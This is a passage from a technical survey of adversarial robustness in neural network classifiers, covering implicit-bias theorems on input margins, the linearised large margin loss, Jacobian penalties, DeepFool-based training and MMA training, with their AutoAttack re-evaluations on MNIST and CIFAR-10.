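- With biases, neuron j outputs max(0, xⱼ/50 − 1). No perturbation shorter than 50 can switch on a neuron of the opposite class or switch off the point's own neuron, so none can flip the prediction.
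- Without biases, neuron j outputs max(0, xⱼ/100). At every training point, the neurons that belong to other points sit exactly at their thresholds. Adding 0.125 to each of the 1,600 coordinates that belong to negative points makes each negative neuron output 0.00125. Together they subtract 2 from the score of a positive point, which falls from 1 to −1. The l2 length of this perturbation is only 5.

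The network without biases has smaller weights, so it has the larger normalised margin, although it is at least ten times easier to fool.

The theorem is more general than the example because it covers every KKT point. For any such network, there is a single vector z, proportional to Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, such that subtracting z from any positive training point or adding it to any negative one flips the network's prediction. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/m), where the constant depends on the balance of the classes.

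The proof for a positive point starts by showing that every training point scores exactly 1. By the second KKT condition, each first-layer weight vector is a sum of training inputs. In a positive neuron, positive examples are added and negative examples are subtracted; in a negative neuron, the signs are reversed. Subtracting z therefore lowers the input of every positive neuron and raises the input of every negative one, and near-orthogonality keeps the cross terms too small to reverse these changes.

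Some negative neurons may be switched off at the original point, but near-orthogonality also limits how far below their thresholds they can be. The first part of the perturbation brings them all to their thresholds, and the rest makes them subtract from the score. Their weights cannot be negligible, because they must give every negative training point a score of −1, so a modest further step is enough to lower the score by 2.

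The perturbation is short because it combines many small moves in nearly orthogonal directions. Their total effect on the score grows in proportion to m, while the length of their sum grows only like √m. If the number of points grows in proportion to d, a perturbation of constant length is enough, even though a network robust to perturbations of order √d exists. For random points on the sphere, the theorem allows about √d points, up to a logarithmic factor, and the perturbation is about d^(1/4) long.

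Since z depends only on the data, it fools every network that gradient flow could converge to, whatever its width. Researchers have observed in practice that one perturbation can fool a network on many images and often fools other networks too.

Vardi and colleagues also tested larger datasets than their theorem covers. They trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points, with d between 100 and 1,000, until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. At least 92% of the training points then scored within 10% of the lowest score, and one perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the predicted labels of all these points. In a separate test with d points, varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons barely changed the perturbation length needed to flip the labels. Because the training labels were random, the networks had no pattern to learn, so the experiments concern only memorised points.

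These results are compatible with what Lyu and Li saw on MNIST, because robustness can improve throughout training and still converge to a level far below the best possible.

### Clustered data and test accuracy

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed the restriction to memorised points. Its data come from k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d, and all points in a cluster share a label. The training set needs only about k points, up to logarithmic factors, to include some from each cluster, and the number of points may be much larger than d.

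When d is large enough, every KKT point of the margin problem classifies almost all new data correctly. But if both classes contain a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length at most a constant times √(d/k) flips almost all of those predictions, although a network with one neuron per cluster withstands perturbations of length up to √d/8. The poor robustness is therefore not a sign of overfitting, and more training data of the same kind would not fix it.

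Frei and colleagues explain this by comparing the trained network to a linear classifier. A linear classifier whose weights are proportional to the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label, almost always separates these data. This classifier responds to movement in the direction of any of the k centres, so an attacker can combine small moves in all of them. Near a given input, the robust network responds only to movement in the direction of that input's own cluster. KKT networks are nonlinear, but they share the linear classifier's sensitivity to all k directions. If the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training point is much more robust than using either the linear classifier or a KKT network.

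### A change of activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept gradient flow and changed the network. In their two-layer networks, a neuron with weights w outputs

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖₂^(p−1)

With p = 1 this is ReLU. For an input of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ReLU output by the cosine of the angle between x and w, raised to the power p − 1. With p = 3 and an angle of 60 degrees, the output is a quarter of what ReLU would give, so a neuron responds strongly only to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights.

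They analysed two classifiers on data with K orthogonal cluster centres of length 1. The first has a neuron along the average direction of each class, which they expect ordinary ReLU training to produce. An l2 perturbation only slightly longer than 1/√K makes it misclassify almost every input. The second has a neuron along each centre and uses p of at least 2. It withstands perturbations up to nearly √2/2, half the distance between two centres. With 100 clusters, the two limits are 0.1 and about 0.71.

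The margin problem suggests why the exponent p matters. Suppose each class has 50 clusters and every centre must score 1 on the correct side. With ReLU, a network with one neuron along each class average needs ½‖θ‖₂² of about 14, while a network with one neuron per centre needs 100. With p = 3, a neuron along the average responds so weakly to each centre that the first network needs about 707, while the second still needs 100. The network with one neuron per centre, which is the more robust of the two, therefore has the smaller weights when p = 3.

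Min and Vidal proved that these two classifiers are robust, but in this paper they only conjectured that training finds them. The conjecture assumes tight clusters, a large training set, a very wide network, very small initial weights and long training. It also requires p to be at least 3 but not too large, because nearly all outputs and gradients vanish when p is too large. The robustness proof requires the Gaussian noise to be small enough, or the dimension high enough, relative to the number of clusters. Their experiments support the conjecture, and on real datasets two-layer networks with the new activation were also much more robust than ReLU ones. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) reports that Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow reaches robust solutions on clustered data with this kind of activation.

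### How fast the input margin grows

Gradient flow can run for an unlimited time, but real training cannot. Smorodinsky and colleagues therefore studied ordinary gradient descent in a case where the implicit bias leads to the most robust solution. Their network has a single input and two ReLU neurons:

Φ(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂)

The training set is a negative point at −1 and a positive point at +1, so the best boundary is at 0 and the best input margin is 1. They proved that gradient descent with a fixed step size of at most 0.5 converges to this margin once the network classifies both points correctly with a low enough loss. They also proved that, for almost all initial weights, the gap between the current margin and the best one shrinks exactly at the rate 1/ln t. They describe this as the first explicit lower bound on how slowly the input margin converges in a nonlinear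 model.

Late in training, the boundary lies at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂). The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the initial weights, while the denominator grows only like ln t. Training can also reduce the margin at first. If the biases start at zero and the weights have the right signs, the boundary starts at 0, moves away as the two neurons grow by different amounts, and then slowly returns.

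Of 10,000 randomly initialised runs, 2,368 learned to classify both points. The numerator settles at 1 or more in about a tenth of such runs. If the numerator is 1, bringing the margin within 0.01 of the optimum requires a denominator of 100, which would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps to reach.

The slow rate matters less if a good margin is enough. In the same case, with the step size of 0.05 used in the experiments, the formula gives a gap of roughly 0.1 after a million steps, so the network would have about 90% of the best margin. The theorem rules out reaching the best margin efficiently, but it does not show that ordinary training leaves this network with a small one.

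### How closely these networks resemble real ones

The negative results concern two-layer networks, and Vardi and colleagues leave deeper ones open. Biases beyond the first layer break homogeneity, although Lyu and Li found that the normalised margin also grew in MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with such biases. Practical training also uses finite steps, often with Adam, and usually stops long before the loss reaches 10⁻³⁰.

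The assumptions about the data are further from practice. For 784-pixel inputs such as MNIST digits, the theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers at most 261 training points, but MNIST has 60,000. Raw images are also far from orthogonal, because pixel values are never negative and most pairs therefore have large inner products. Vardi and colleagues also give a version for datasets of any size, but it places the same restrictions on the points with the lowest score.

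The cluster theorem allows large datasets but few clusters. With d = 3,072 input dimensions, as in CIFAR-10, and noise of 1/√d per coordinate, it permits at most nine clusters. With noise of size 1, two clusters would require about 1.4 million dimensions. The constants in such proofs are often stricter than necessary, and the experiments of Vardi and colleagues suggest that the effect occurs well beyond the proven range.

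Attacks that transfer between real networks fit this theory but do not establish that implicit bias is the cause, since Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument also predicts vulnerability in high dimensions. The theorems do show that a large normalised margin, high test accuracy and unlimited training time do not together guarantee a large input margin. This is a reason to include the input margin in the training objective, as MMA training does.

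## The linearised large margin loss

The exact input margin of a deep network is intractable to compute, so a training objective that rewards it needs an estimate. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, estimated the margin by treating the network as linear around each training image. Their loss works with any architecture and any lp norm, and they used it to train an ImageNet network. In 2018 the loss seemed to make networks much harder to fool, but a 2025 test using AutoAttack found that a simplified version gave no robustness.

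### Deriving the distance

Let fᵢ(x) be the score of class i. The distance from x to the boundary between classes i and j is the length of the smallest perturbation δ for which

fᵢ(x + δ) = fⱼ(x + δ)

Close to x, each score is approximately f(x) + δ·∇f(x), where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the input. Write a for the gradient difference ∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x). The condition then becomes linear in δ:

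a·δ = fⱼ(x) − fᵢ(x)

As with any linear score, a perturbation changes this difference by at most its own length times the dual norm of a, written ‖a‖q. To close the whole gap, it needs a length of at least

d = |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| / ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x)‖q

A perturbation in the most damaging direction needs exactly this length, so d is the distance to the linearised boundary.

The approximation is exact if both scores are linear. For two classes with scores fᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, the gradient difference is w = w₁ − w₂ at every input. The l2 distance is then |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, where b = b₁ − b₂. This is the margin that a support vector machine maximises.

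### From a distance to a loss

The loss asks every training image to stay at least γ away from the boundary with each other class. For an image with label y and another class i, it is

max(0, γ + (fᵢ(x) − f_y(x)) / ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f_y(x)‖q)

When γ = 1, a correctly classified image at an estimated distance of 1.5 from the boundary has no loss, and one at 0.4 has a loss of 0.6. An image 0.4 away on the wrong side has a loss of 1.4, because it would have to move 0.4 to reach the boundary and another 1 beyond it. Elsayed and colleagues took the sum or the maximum of the losses for the different classes, and added a cross-entropy term with a small weight to speed up training.

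Unlike with a hard-margin SVM, the user has to choose γ. If γ is far too large, the hinge never reaches zero, and minimising the loss increases the average distance instead of the smallest. This apparently happened in the CIFAR-10 experiments, which used values of γ from 5,000 to 20,000, while the estimated distance at the input averaged about 100 on test images.

A classifier can have a large average margin but a small minimum margin. Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) showed this in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* for a linear classifier with two classes of equal size. Maximising the average signed distance puts the boundary at right angles to the line between the two class means, even if some training points then lie very close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

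### How linearisation misjudges the distance

The estimate d uses only the slope at x, so it is wrong if the slope changes on the way to the boundary. Suppose that a network has a single input and that its score difference is

g(x) = 1 − x²

The true boundaries are at −1 and 1. The slope at x has size 2|x|, so the estimated distance is |1 − x²| / (2|x|).

| Input | Score difference | Size of slope | Estimated distance | True distance |
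|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 4.95 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −3 | 4 | 0.75 | 1 |

At 0.1 and 0.5 the curve gets steeper towards the boundary, so the formula overstates the distance (by a factor of 5.5 at 0.1). At 2 the curve flattens towards the boundary, so the formula understates it. With γ = 0.7, the loss for the input at 0.5 would be zero, although a perturbation of just over 0.5 changes its class.

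The estimate can also rise without the boundary moving. Replacing x² with x⁴ leaves the boundaries at −1 and 1 but flattens the curve around 0.5, where the estimate rises from 0.75 to 1.875. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the formula is exact if the nearest boundary point lies in the same linear piece as the input. Otherwise the estimate can be too high or too low. Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee, covered in a later section, avoids this problem by using the largest gradient difference in a neighbourhood of the input.

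### Margins at hidden layers

Elsayed and colleagues also applied the loss inside the network. The output of layer ℓ, h_ℓ, is the input to all the layers after it, so the same formula, using gradients with respect to h_ℓ instead of x, estimates how far h_ℓ is from a change of class. The full loss adds up these terms over the chosen layers.

A hidden margin has the same weakness as a logit margin, because its scale is arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 changes no prediction but makes the margin between those layers ten times as large. Dividing a hidden margin by the Lipschitz constant of the layers before it would give a distance in input space, but the loss does not control that constant. At the output layer, the estimated distance is the difference between two logits divided by a fixed number, so the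 loss there rewards large logits directly.

### The constant denominator and the cost of training

The loss contains gradients with respect to the input, so differentiating it with respect to the weights requires second derivatives. To avoid these, Elsayed and colleagues recomputed the denominator at every step but treated it as a constant when they updated the weights. On MNIST this made very little difference to accuracy and saved a lot of memory. For ImageNet they also compared the correct class with only the highest-scoring other class. Training took 20 to 60% longer than with cross-entropy, but the trained network ran at the same speed.

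The shortcut changes what training rewards. For a linear classifier with w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), the true gradient of the margin with respect to w is (0.16, −0.12). This is perpendicular to w, so a small step along it turns the boundary but, to first order, does not change the length of w. Treating the denominator as constant gives a gradient of (0.4, 0.2). A step along this gradient also turns the boundary, but most of the step lengthens w, which increases the score without increasing the distance from x to the boundary. In a deep network, the shortcut likewise rewards larger score differences but does not directly reward smaller input gradients.

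### The experiments of 2018

The MNIST network had two convolutional and two fully connected hidden layers. The CIFAR-10 network was a residual network with 58 convolutional layers, and the ImageNet network was Inception v3. On unperturbed images, networks trained with the margin loss were about as accurate as those trained with cross-entropy, at 99.4% on MNIST, around 90% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on ImageNet.

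All the attacks were either FGSM or iterative FGSM, which takes many smaller steps and resembles PGD without a random start. Some were white-box attacks, which use the gradients of the defended network. Others were black-box attacks, in which the attacker perturbed images to fool an ordinary cross-entropy network and then tried them on the defended one. Elsayed and colleagues reported improvements over common baselines of up to 21% on MNIST, 14% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on ImageNet, which came from different kinds of attack:

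- **MNIST:** They did not say which attack gave the 21%. In one black-box example with a perturbation size of 0.1, the cross-entropy network kept 67% accuracy and the best margin network 90%, a difference of 23 points.
- **CIFAR-10:** The 14% was for a black-box attack of size 0.1 on a network trained with an l1 margin.
- **ImageNet:** White-box FGSM of size 0.1 left the cross-entropy network with 33% accuracy and the l1 margin network with 44%.

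If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation size of 0.1 is about 25/255, roughly six times the l-infinity limit that RobustBench later set for ImageNet. If an undefended network still classifies a third of its images correctly at this size, the attack was probably weak. The black-box results are also limited evidence, since they show only that perturbations made for one network transferred less well to another.

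On MNIST, networks with margins at all layers resisted attacks better than those with a margin only at the input. One margin network did better under white-box attack than a network trained with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Part of this advantage may have been illusory, because the all-layer loss directly rewards large logits, which can leave gradient attacks without a usable gradient.

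The large margin loss also improved accuracy without an adversary, and these gains do not depend on the strength of any attack. When 80% of the MNIST training labels were wrong, the network with an l2 margin reached 96.4% test accuracy, against 93.9% for cross-entropy. With only 68 training digits, the l-infinity version was about 3.7 percentage points more accurate than cross-entropy.

### A later test with AutoAttack

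Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, retested the loss on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, less than a third of the size in the 2018 examples. They used VGG-16, an older 16-layer architecture, and measured the margin only at the input and only against the highest-scoring wrong class.

Brooks and colleagues compared the 2018 loss with DyART, a more elaborate method from *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). DyART begins with ordinary training, called burn-in. It then finds the nearest boundary point with FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, and applies an exponential penalty that concentrates on the smallest margins. To reduce the computation this search needs, it uses a smoothed "soft" boundary that combines all the wrong classes. It also computes how the margin changes with the weights,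 as MMA training does, instead of holding part of the formula constant. Brooks and colleagues added some of these components to the 2018 loss and attacked each network with AutoAttack and with APGD-CE, the component of AutoAttack that raises the cross-entropy loss.

| Training method | No attack | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| 2018 margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
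| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and a heavily weighted exponential penalty | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With distances from FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With FAB and the soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Under APGD-CE alone, one variant of the 2018 loss looks considerably more robust than DyART. AutoAttack reduces that variant's accuracy to 0.13% but hardly changes DyART's. Saturated gradients are a plausible cause, because the constant denominator encourages large logits and APGD-CE depends on the cross-entropy gradient. Brooks and colleagues did not test this explanation. Croce and Hein found other defences on which AutoAttack did much better than any version of PGD, and attributed this to FAB, which is less sensitive to gradient masking.

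Brooks and colleagues concluded that burn-in and the exponential penalty greatly improve robustness, but this conclusion rests on the APGD-CE results, which AutoAttack almost entirely overturned. They attributed DyART's success to its more accurate margin gradients, which is plausible because better distance estimates alone did not help. However, they never tested DyART without those gradients and with everything else unchanged, so they did not isolate the gradients' effect. They also left out the hidden-layer margins that had worked best in 2018, so their results are strong evidence against the input-only loss but do not directly test the full loss.

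### Penalising the Jacobian

Two years before this loss, Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, had approached the same ratio from the other side. The Jacobian of a network at an input is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value. Its spectral norm is the most by which the network can amplify a very small l2 perturbation there. Their main theorem bounds the l2 input margin from below, in effect by

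logit margin / (√2 · largest spectral norm of the Jacobian near x)

Their printed definition multiplies the logit margin by √2 instead of dividing by it, which makes the bound twice as large as it should be. For the two scores x and −x at x = 1, the printed version gives a bound of 2, but the decision boundary is only 1 away.

The theorem uses the largest Jacobian norm over the whole neighbourhood, so curvature cannot invalidate it, but that maximum is hard to compute. Sokolić and colleagues therefore penalised the Jacobian only at the training points. They also replaced its spectral norm with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller and is easier to differentiate. A version that needs less computation handles one layer at a time and uses one randomly chosen output per image.

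The Jacobian penalty reduces the denominator and relies on the classification loss to keep the numerator large, whereas the 2018 loss treats the denominator as constant and increases the numerator. Both use gradients at the training points, which may differ from those elsewhere. In networks trained without the penalty, Sokolić and colleagues found that greater depth reduced the largest Jacobian norm on the training images but increased it on the test images.

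The experiments measured generalisation by comparing accuracy on unperturbed images. The penalty helped most when data were scarce. It raised accuracy from 60.86% to 66.15% with 2,500 CIFAR-10 training images, and from 87.44% to 88.95% with 50,000.

### Following an attack to the boundary

Linearising repeatedly gives a more accurate estimate. The DeepFool attack moves the input to the linearised boundary, linearises the network again at the new point, and repeats this until the prediction changes. *Deep Defense* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2018) added the length of the DeepFool perturbation to the training objective and backpropagated through all the steps of the attack. Guo and Zhang later described the loss of Elsayed and colleagues as a simplified and efficient version of this method.

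Repeated steps correct some errors but not all. In the curved example, DeepFool starts at 2 and moves by 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025, which brings it almost exactly to the boundary at 1. But from 0.5, the first step of 0.75 crosses the boundary, so the attack stops and overestimates the true distance, which is 0.5. DeepFool's estimate is still the length of a perturbation that changes the class, which a single linearisation does not guarantee.

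*Deep Defense* used an exponential penalty so that images already far from the boundary would not dominate training. On a small CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy under PGD from 21.3% to 45.1%, while Parseval training reached 27.9%, all at a perturbation size of only 0.01 (about 2.5/255). On two ImageNet networks, the average DeepFool perturbation grew by about half, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. These experiments predate AutoAttack, so the gains are less certain than they first seemed.

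The 2019 version, adversarial margin maximisation (AMM), aimed mainly at improving generalisation. Among the correctly classified images in a batch, it enlarges only the smallest margin in each class, and only if that margin is also among the smallest 20% overall. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet, the average DeepFool margin grew from 0.82 to 1.74, and the error on unperturbed images fell slightly, from 23.85% to 23.54%. DeepFool was used both to train these networks and to measure their margins, which favours AMM.

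Yan and colleagues also tested treating the denominator as constant. A fully connected MNIST network had an error of 1.79% with ordinary training, 1.46% with AMM when they held the gradient terms constant, and 0.90% with AMM and the full derivative. Elsayed and colleagues had seen almost no difference, but they used a different network and loss. Both comparisons measured accuracy only on unperturbed digits, so neither shows how holding the terms constant affects robustness. Backpropagating through the attack made each epoch of AMM take 6 to 14 times as long as an epoch of ordinary training and required two to four times the GPU memory.

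## MMA training

The linearised margin loss estimates the distance to the decision boundary from the network's slope at the training image, and AutoAttack broke networks trained with it. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) proposed max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which runs an attack to find the boundary and then lowers the loss at the point where the attack reaches it. This amounts to adversarial training in which each image's perturbation size equals its current margin. In the original tests, MMA training matched ordinary adversarial training and needed less tuning. Under AutoAttack, however, the MMA-trained CIFAR-10 network was less robust to l-infinity perturbations than an ordinary adversarially trained one.

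### The shortest successful perturbation

A perturbation δ of an image x with label y succeeds if it raises some wrong class's logit to at least the level of the correct one. The logit margin loss measures how close it comes:

L(δ) = max over j ≠ y of fⱼ(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ)

L(δ) is the logit margin with its sign reversed, so it is negative when the network classifies the input correctly and zero on the decision boundary. The shortest successful perturbation, δ*, is the smallest δ for which L(δ) ≥ 0, and its length is the input margin.

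Suppose a small change to the weights lowers L at δ*. The point x + δ* was on the boundary and is now on the correct side. Every shorter perturbation already failed and still fails if the change to the weights is small enough, so the shortest successful perturbation is now longer. The argument is valid only if δ* is unique. If another perturbation of the same length also succeeds, the boundary may stay where it is in that direction, or even move closer.

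For a smooth network and the l2 norm, the margin has an exact gradient with respect to the weights θ:

∇θ margin = −∇θL(δ*) / ‖∇δL(δ*)‖₂

Ding and colleagues' printed formula lacks the minus sign, but their algorithm moves the weights in the right direction. For ReLU networks, which are not smooth, they prove only that some direction lowers the loss at δ* and thereby increases the margin.

The linear classifier from the previous section shows the benefit of evaluating the gradient at the boundary. With w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), the gradient of w·x with respect to w is the input. Evaluating it at the nearest boundary point, (0.8, −0.6), and dividing by the slope of 5 gives the true gradient of the margin, (0.16, −0.12), without second derivatives. The loss of Elsayed and colleagues evaluates it at x instead, which mostly lengthens w. Lengthening w has no effect at the boundary point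 because the score there is zero.

### The hinge threshold and the soft logit margin

The objective that Ding and colleagues set out to minimise is

Σ over correctly classified images of max(0, d_max − margin) + β · Σ over misclassified images of the classification loss

The hinge threshold d_max works like γ in the linearised loss, so enlarging a margin beyond it does not reduce the loss further. A misclassified image has no margin to enlarge, so MMA training applies an ordinary classification loss to it. The objective maximises the average margin, whereas the hard-margin SVM maximises the smallest margin in the training set.

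In practice the gradient of L was unstable, because the highest-scoring wrong class can change abruptly from one point to the next. The soft logit margin loss replaces the maximum with a smooth function of all the wrong classes:

L_soft = ln( Σ over j ≠ y of exp(fⱼ) ) − f_y

The soft logit margin loss is never smaller than the logit margin loss L and exceeds it by at most ln(K − 1) for K classes, or about 2.2 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. It equals zero where the softmax probability of the correct class is exactly 50%. These points form a soft boundary between the image and the true decision boundary, so the image's distance to the soft boundary is a lower bound on its margin.

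The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of L_soft multiplied by one minus the probability of the correct class. On the soft boundary that factor is one half, so the algorithm can minimise cross-entropy at the perturbed image. Saturation cannot make the gradient vanish there, however large the network's logits are elsewhere.

This shortcut omits the division by the slope. The update for a single image still points in the right direction, but in a batch, images near a steep part of the boundary get more weight than they would in the true gradient of the average margin.

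### Searching for the perturbation

MMA training can only approximate δ*. For each training image, the algorithm stores a perturbation length and runs PGD within it, using ten steps on CIFAR-10. It then lengthens the resulting perturbation in the same direction if the prediction hasn't changed, or shortens it if it has. Ten rounds of bisection locate the point where L_soft crosses zero, and the algorithm starts from the new length in the next epoch. It excludes images whose margin appears to exceed d_max from the adversarial part of the loss for that update.

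The bisection searches along only one direction, so the perturbation it finds may be longer than the shortest adversarial one. The search can then overestimate an image's margin, and training can leave the image out while its margin is still too small.

A first version of the method made the loss very flat around each image, which weakened the PGD search that training depends on. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way with a threshold of 32/255 kept 53.70% accuracy at 8/255 against direct PGD attacks. When Ding and colleagues also tried perturbations made for other networks, accuracy fell to 46.31%. They therefore added a cross-entropy loss on unperturbed images. For a correctly classified image, this loss gets one third of the weight, and cross-entropy on the perturbed copy gets two thirds.

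The gap between the two kinds of test shrank from 7.39 to 3.02 percentage points. Oddly, the additional training on unperturbed images reduced accuracy on such images from 86.11% to 84.36%, while robust accuracy rose to 47.18%. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the steeper loss surface, which strengthens the attack during training.

### What a fixed perturbation size does to the margin

Ordinary adversarial training uses the same perturbation size ε for every image. Ding and colleagues proved how this relates to the margin of a single image when the loss is L. Let ρ be the highest loss that any perturbation within ε reaches before an update. If the update lowers this worst-case loss, the shortest perturbation that reaches the old value ρ cannot become shorter. What this implies depends on ε:

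- If ε equals the margin, ρ is zero and that shortest perturbation is δ* itself, so the margin cannot shrink.
- If ε is smaller than the margin, ρ is negative, and the length that training increases is a lower bound on the margin.
- If ε is larger than the margin, ρ is positive, and the length that training increases is an upper bound on the margin.

For example, suppose the attacker can push an input in only one direction and the loss starts as L(δ) = δ − 1, so the margin is 1. Both updates in this table reduce the worst-case loss and the margin.

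| ε | Loss after the update | Worst loss within ε | Shortest perturbation that reaches the old worst loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2δ − 1.6 | −0.5 → −0.6 | 0.5 → 0.55 | 1 → 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5δ − 0.4 | 1 → 0.6 | 2 → 2.8 | 1 → 0.8 |

With ε = 0.5, the lower bound guarantees that the new margin is at least 0.55, so the input remains safe from the perturbations used in training. With ε = 2, the bound of 2.8 is an upper bound, so it doesn't guarantee any minimum margin.

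The theorem is consistent with the failure of adversarial training at large perturbation sizes. A CIFAR-10 network trained with ε = 24/255 reached only about 10% accuracy, which is chance level. When Ding and colleagues instead raised ε gradually from zero to 24/255 over 50 epochs, the network reached 58.36% accuracy on unperturbed images and 41.13% under perturbations of size 8/255. But training with ε = 8/255 works well, even though it also starts by raising an upper bound on the margin, because most margins are close to zero when training begins. The theorem therefore explains how a large ε can do harm, but it can't be used to predict which values are too large.

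Ding and colleagues measured the margin of each of 500 CIFAR-10 training images after every epoch, using DDN, an attack that searches for short l2 perturbations. They compared MMA training with a threshold of 3.0 against PGD training with ε = 2.5. At the end of training, 20.4% of the images had margins below 0.05 with MMA and 37.8% with PGD, which had also pushed some margins beyond 2.5. They concluded that PGD training stops increasing the margins of hard images but keeps increasing those of easy ones. However, an ε of 2.5 is five times the usual l2 limit for CIFAR-10, which puts PGD training at a disadvantage. Both percentages probably also include misclassified images, whose margin is zero by definition.

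### The original CIFAR-10 results

The main l-infinity comparison used ten 100-step PGD attacks on each network, plus the perturbations that the same procedure produced for 31 other models. An image counted as robust only if all 320 attacks failed. In the table, the number after each method is its ε or its hinge threshold, in units of 1/255.

| Network | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
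|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 26.63% | 12.33% |
| PGD-16 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 33.64% | 22.73% |
| MMA-12 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 24.07% | 11.45% |
| MMA-32 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 31.49% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 33.04% | 18.23% |

At 8/255, MMA-32 was only 0.7 points ahead of PGD-8. Its advantage was larger at 12/255 and 16/255, where PGD training could match it only by losing about 15 points of ordinary accuracy. MMA training was also much less sensitive to its setting. With a threshold of 32/255, a margin that no known CIFAR-10 network achieves on most images, the network stayed accurate, whereas PGD training collapsed at 24/255. On MNIST with l-infinity perturbations, raising ε gradually worked as well as MMA training.

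TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, did better than MMA-32 at every perturbation size up to 12/255. Its loss is the cross-entropy on the unperturbed image plus a second term, weighted by a constant β, that measures how far a perturbation can move the network's predicted probabilities from those it gives the unperturbed image. Only the cross-entropy uses the label, so the second term rewards consistency even when the prediction is wrong. Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES network instead of training it in their own set-up, but TRADES also did much better in a later comparison with identical architectures, described below.

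### Why AutoAttack found less robustness

Croce and Hein tested MMA-32 with AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 8/255 and measured 41.44% accuracy, down from the reported 47.18%. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.04%, so MMA lost its small lead over ordinary adversarial training and fell behind. TRADES kept 53.08% at a nearly identical size of 0.031.

Almost all of MMA's drop came from targeted attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds if any wrong class wins, and in practice it usually pushes towards the wrong class that currently scores highest. A targeted attack pushes towards one chosen wrong class, then restarts with another. With AutoAttack's ratio-based loss, MMA-32's accuracy was 50.26% under the untargeted attack and 41.74% under the targeted one. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, the difference was only 1.75 points.

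All 320 attacks in the original evaluation were untargeted, so using many of them did not make up for their similarity. Ding and colleagues had also checked for misleading gradients with SPSA, an attack that uses only the network's outputs. On the first 100 test images, SPSA found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation. An untargeted attack tries to raise the highest wrong logit and lower the correct one, so it follows the sum of two gradients. If one gradient is much larger, it alone determines the direction, which may be wrong. In the paper's one-dimensional illustration, moving right lowers the correct logit quickly but never far enough to change the class, while moving left changes the class by raising the wrong logit. The combined gradient points right, so the attack fails even though an adversarial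 example exists within the attack's perturbation limit.

MMA training may leave all the wrong classes about equally far from the input, because it always pushes away the nearest part of the boundary. Once the nearest wrong class is no closer than the next, training starts pushing the next one away as well. No single wrong class then gives the attack a strong direction.

To get around the problem, Ma and colleagues optimised only one of the two logits for the first 20 of an attack's 100 steps, switching logits at each restart. MMA-32 kept 47.96% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 43.82% under this attack. Adding targets lowered this to 41.45%, almost the same as under AutoAttack. Changing only the start of an untargeted attack therefore removed about 4 of the 6.5 points by which PGD had overestimated the model's accuracy.

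This is good evidence that the direction of the gradient made PGD less effective, but weaker evidence that MMA training is the cause. Ma and colleagues ran a controlled experiment only on label smoothing, which trains a network to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes. Adding it to an undefended network raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, but accuracy under their own attack stayed at 0%. They argued that MMA training has a similar effect but did not isolate that effect.

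This problem did not affect every MMA network. One trained against l2 perturbations had 66.09% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 0.5, close to the reported 66.18%. Four other l2 defences in the same test scored higher, between 66.44% and 72.91%. On MNIST, with l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3, the MMA network kept 91.40% accuracy, compared with 88.50% for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

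### DyART and the speed of the decision boundary

The theorems about MMA training consider one image at a time, but a training step changes the boundary for all images at once. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, which introduced DyART, measures what happens to each of them. It defines the speed of the boundary relative to an image as the rate at which that image's margin grows during training. If φ is the logit margin and x̂ is the boundary point nearest to the image, then

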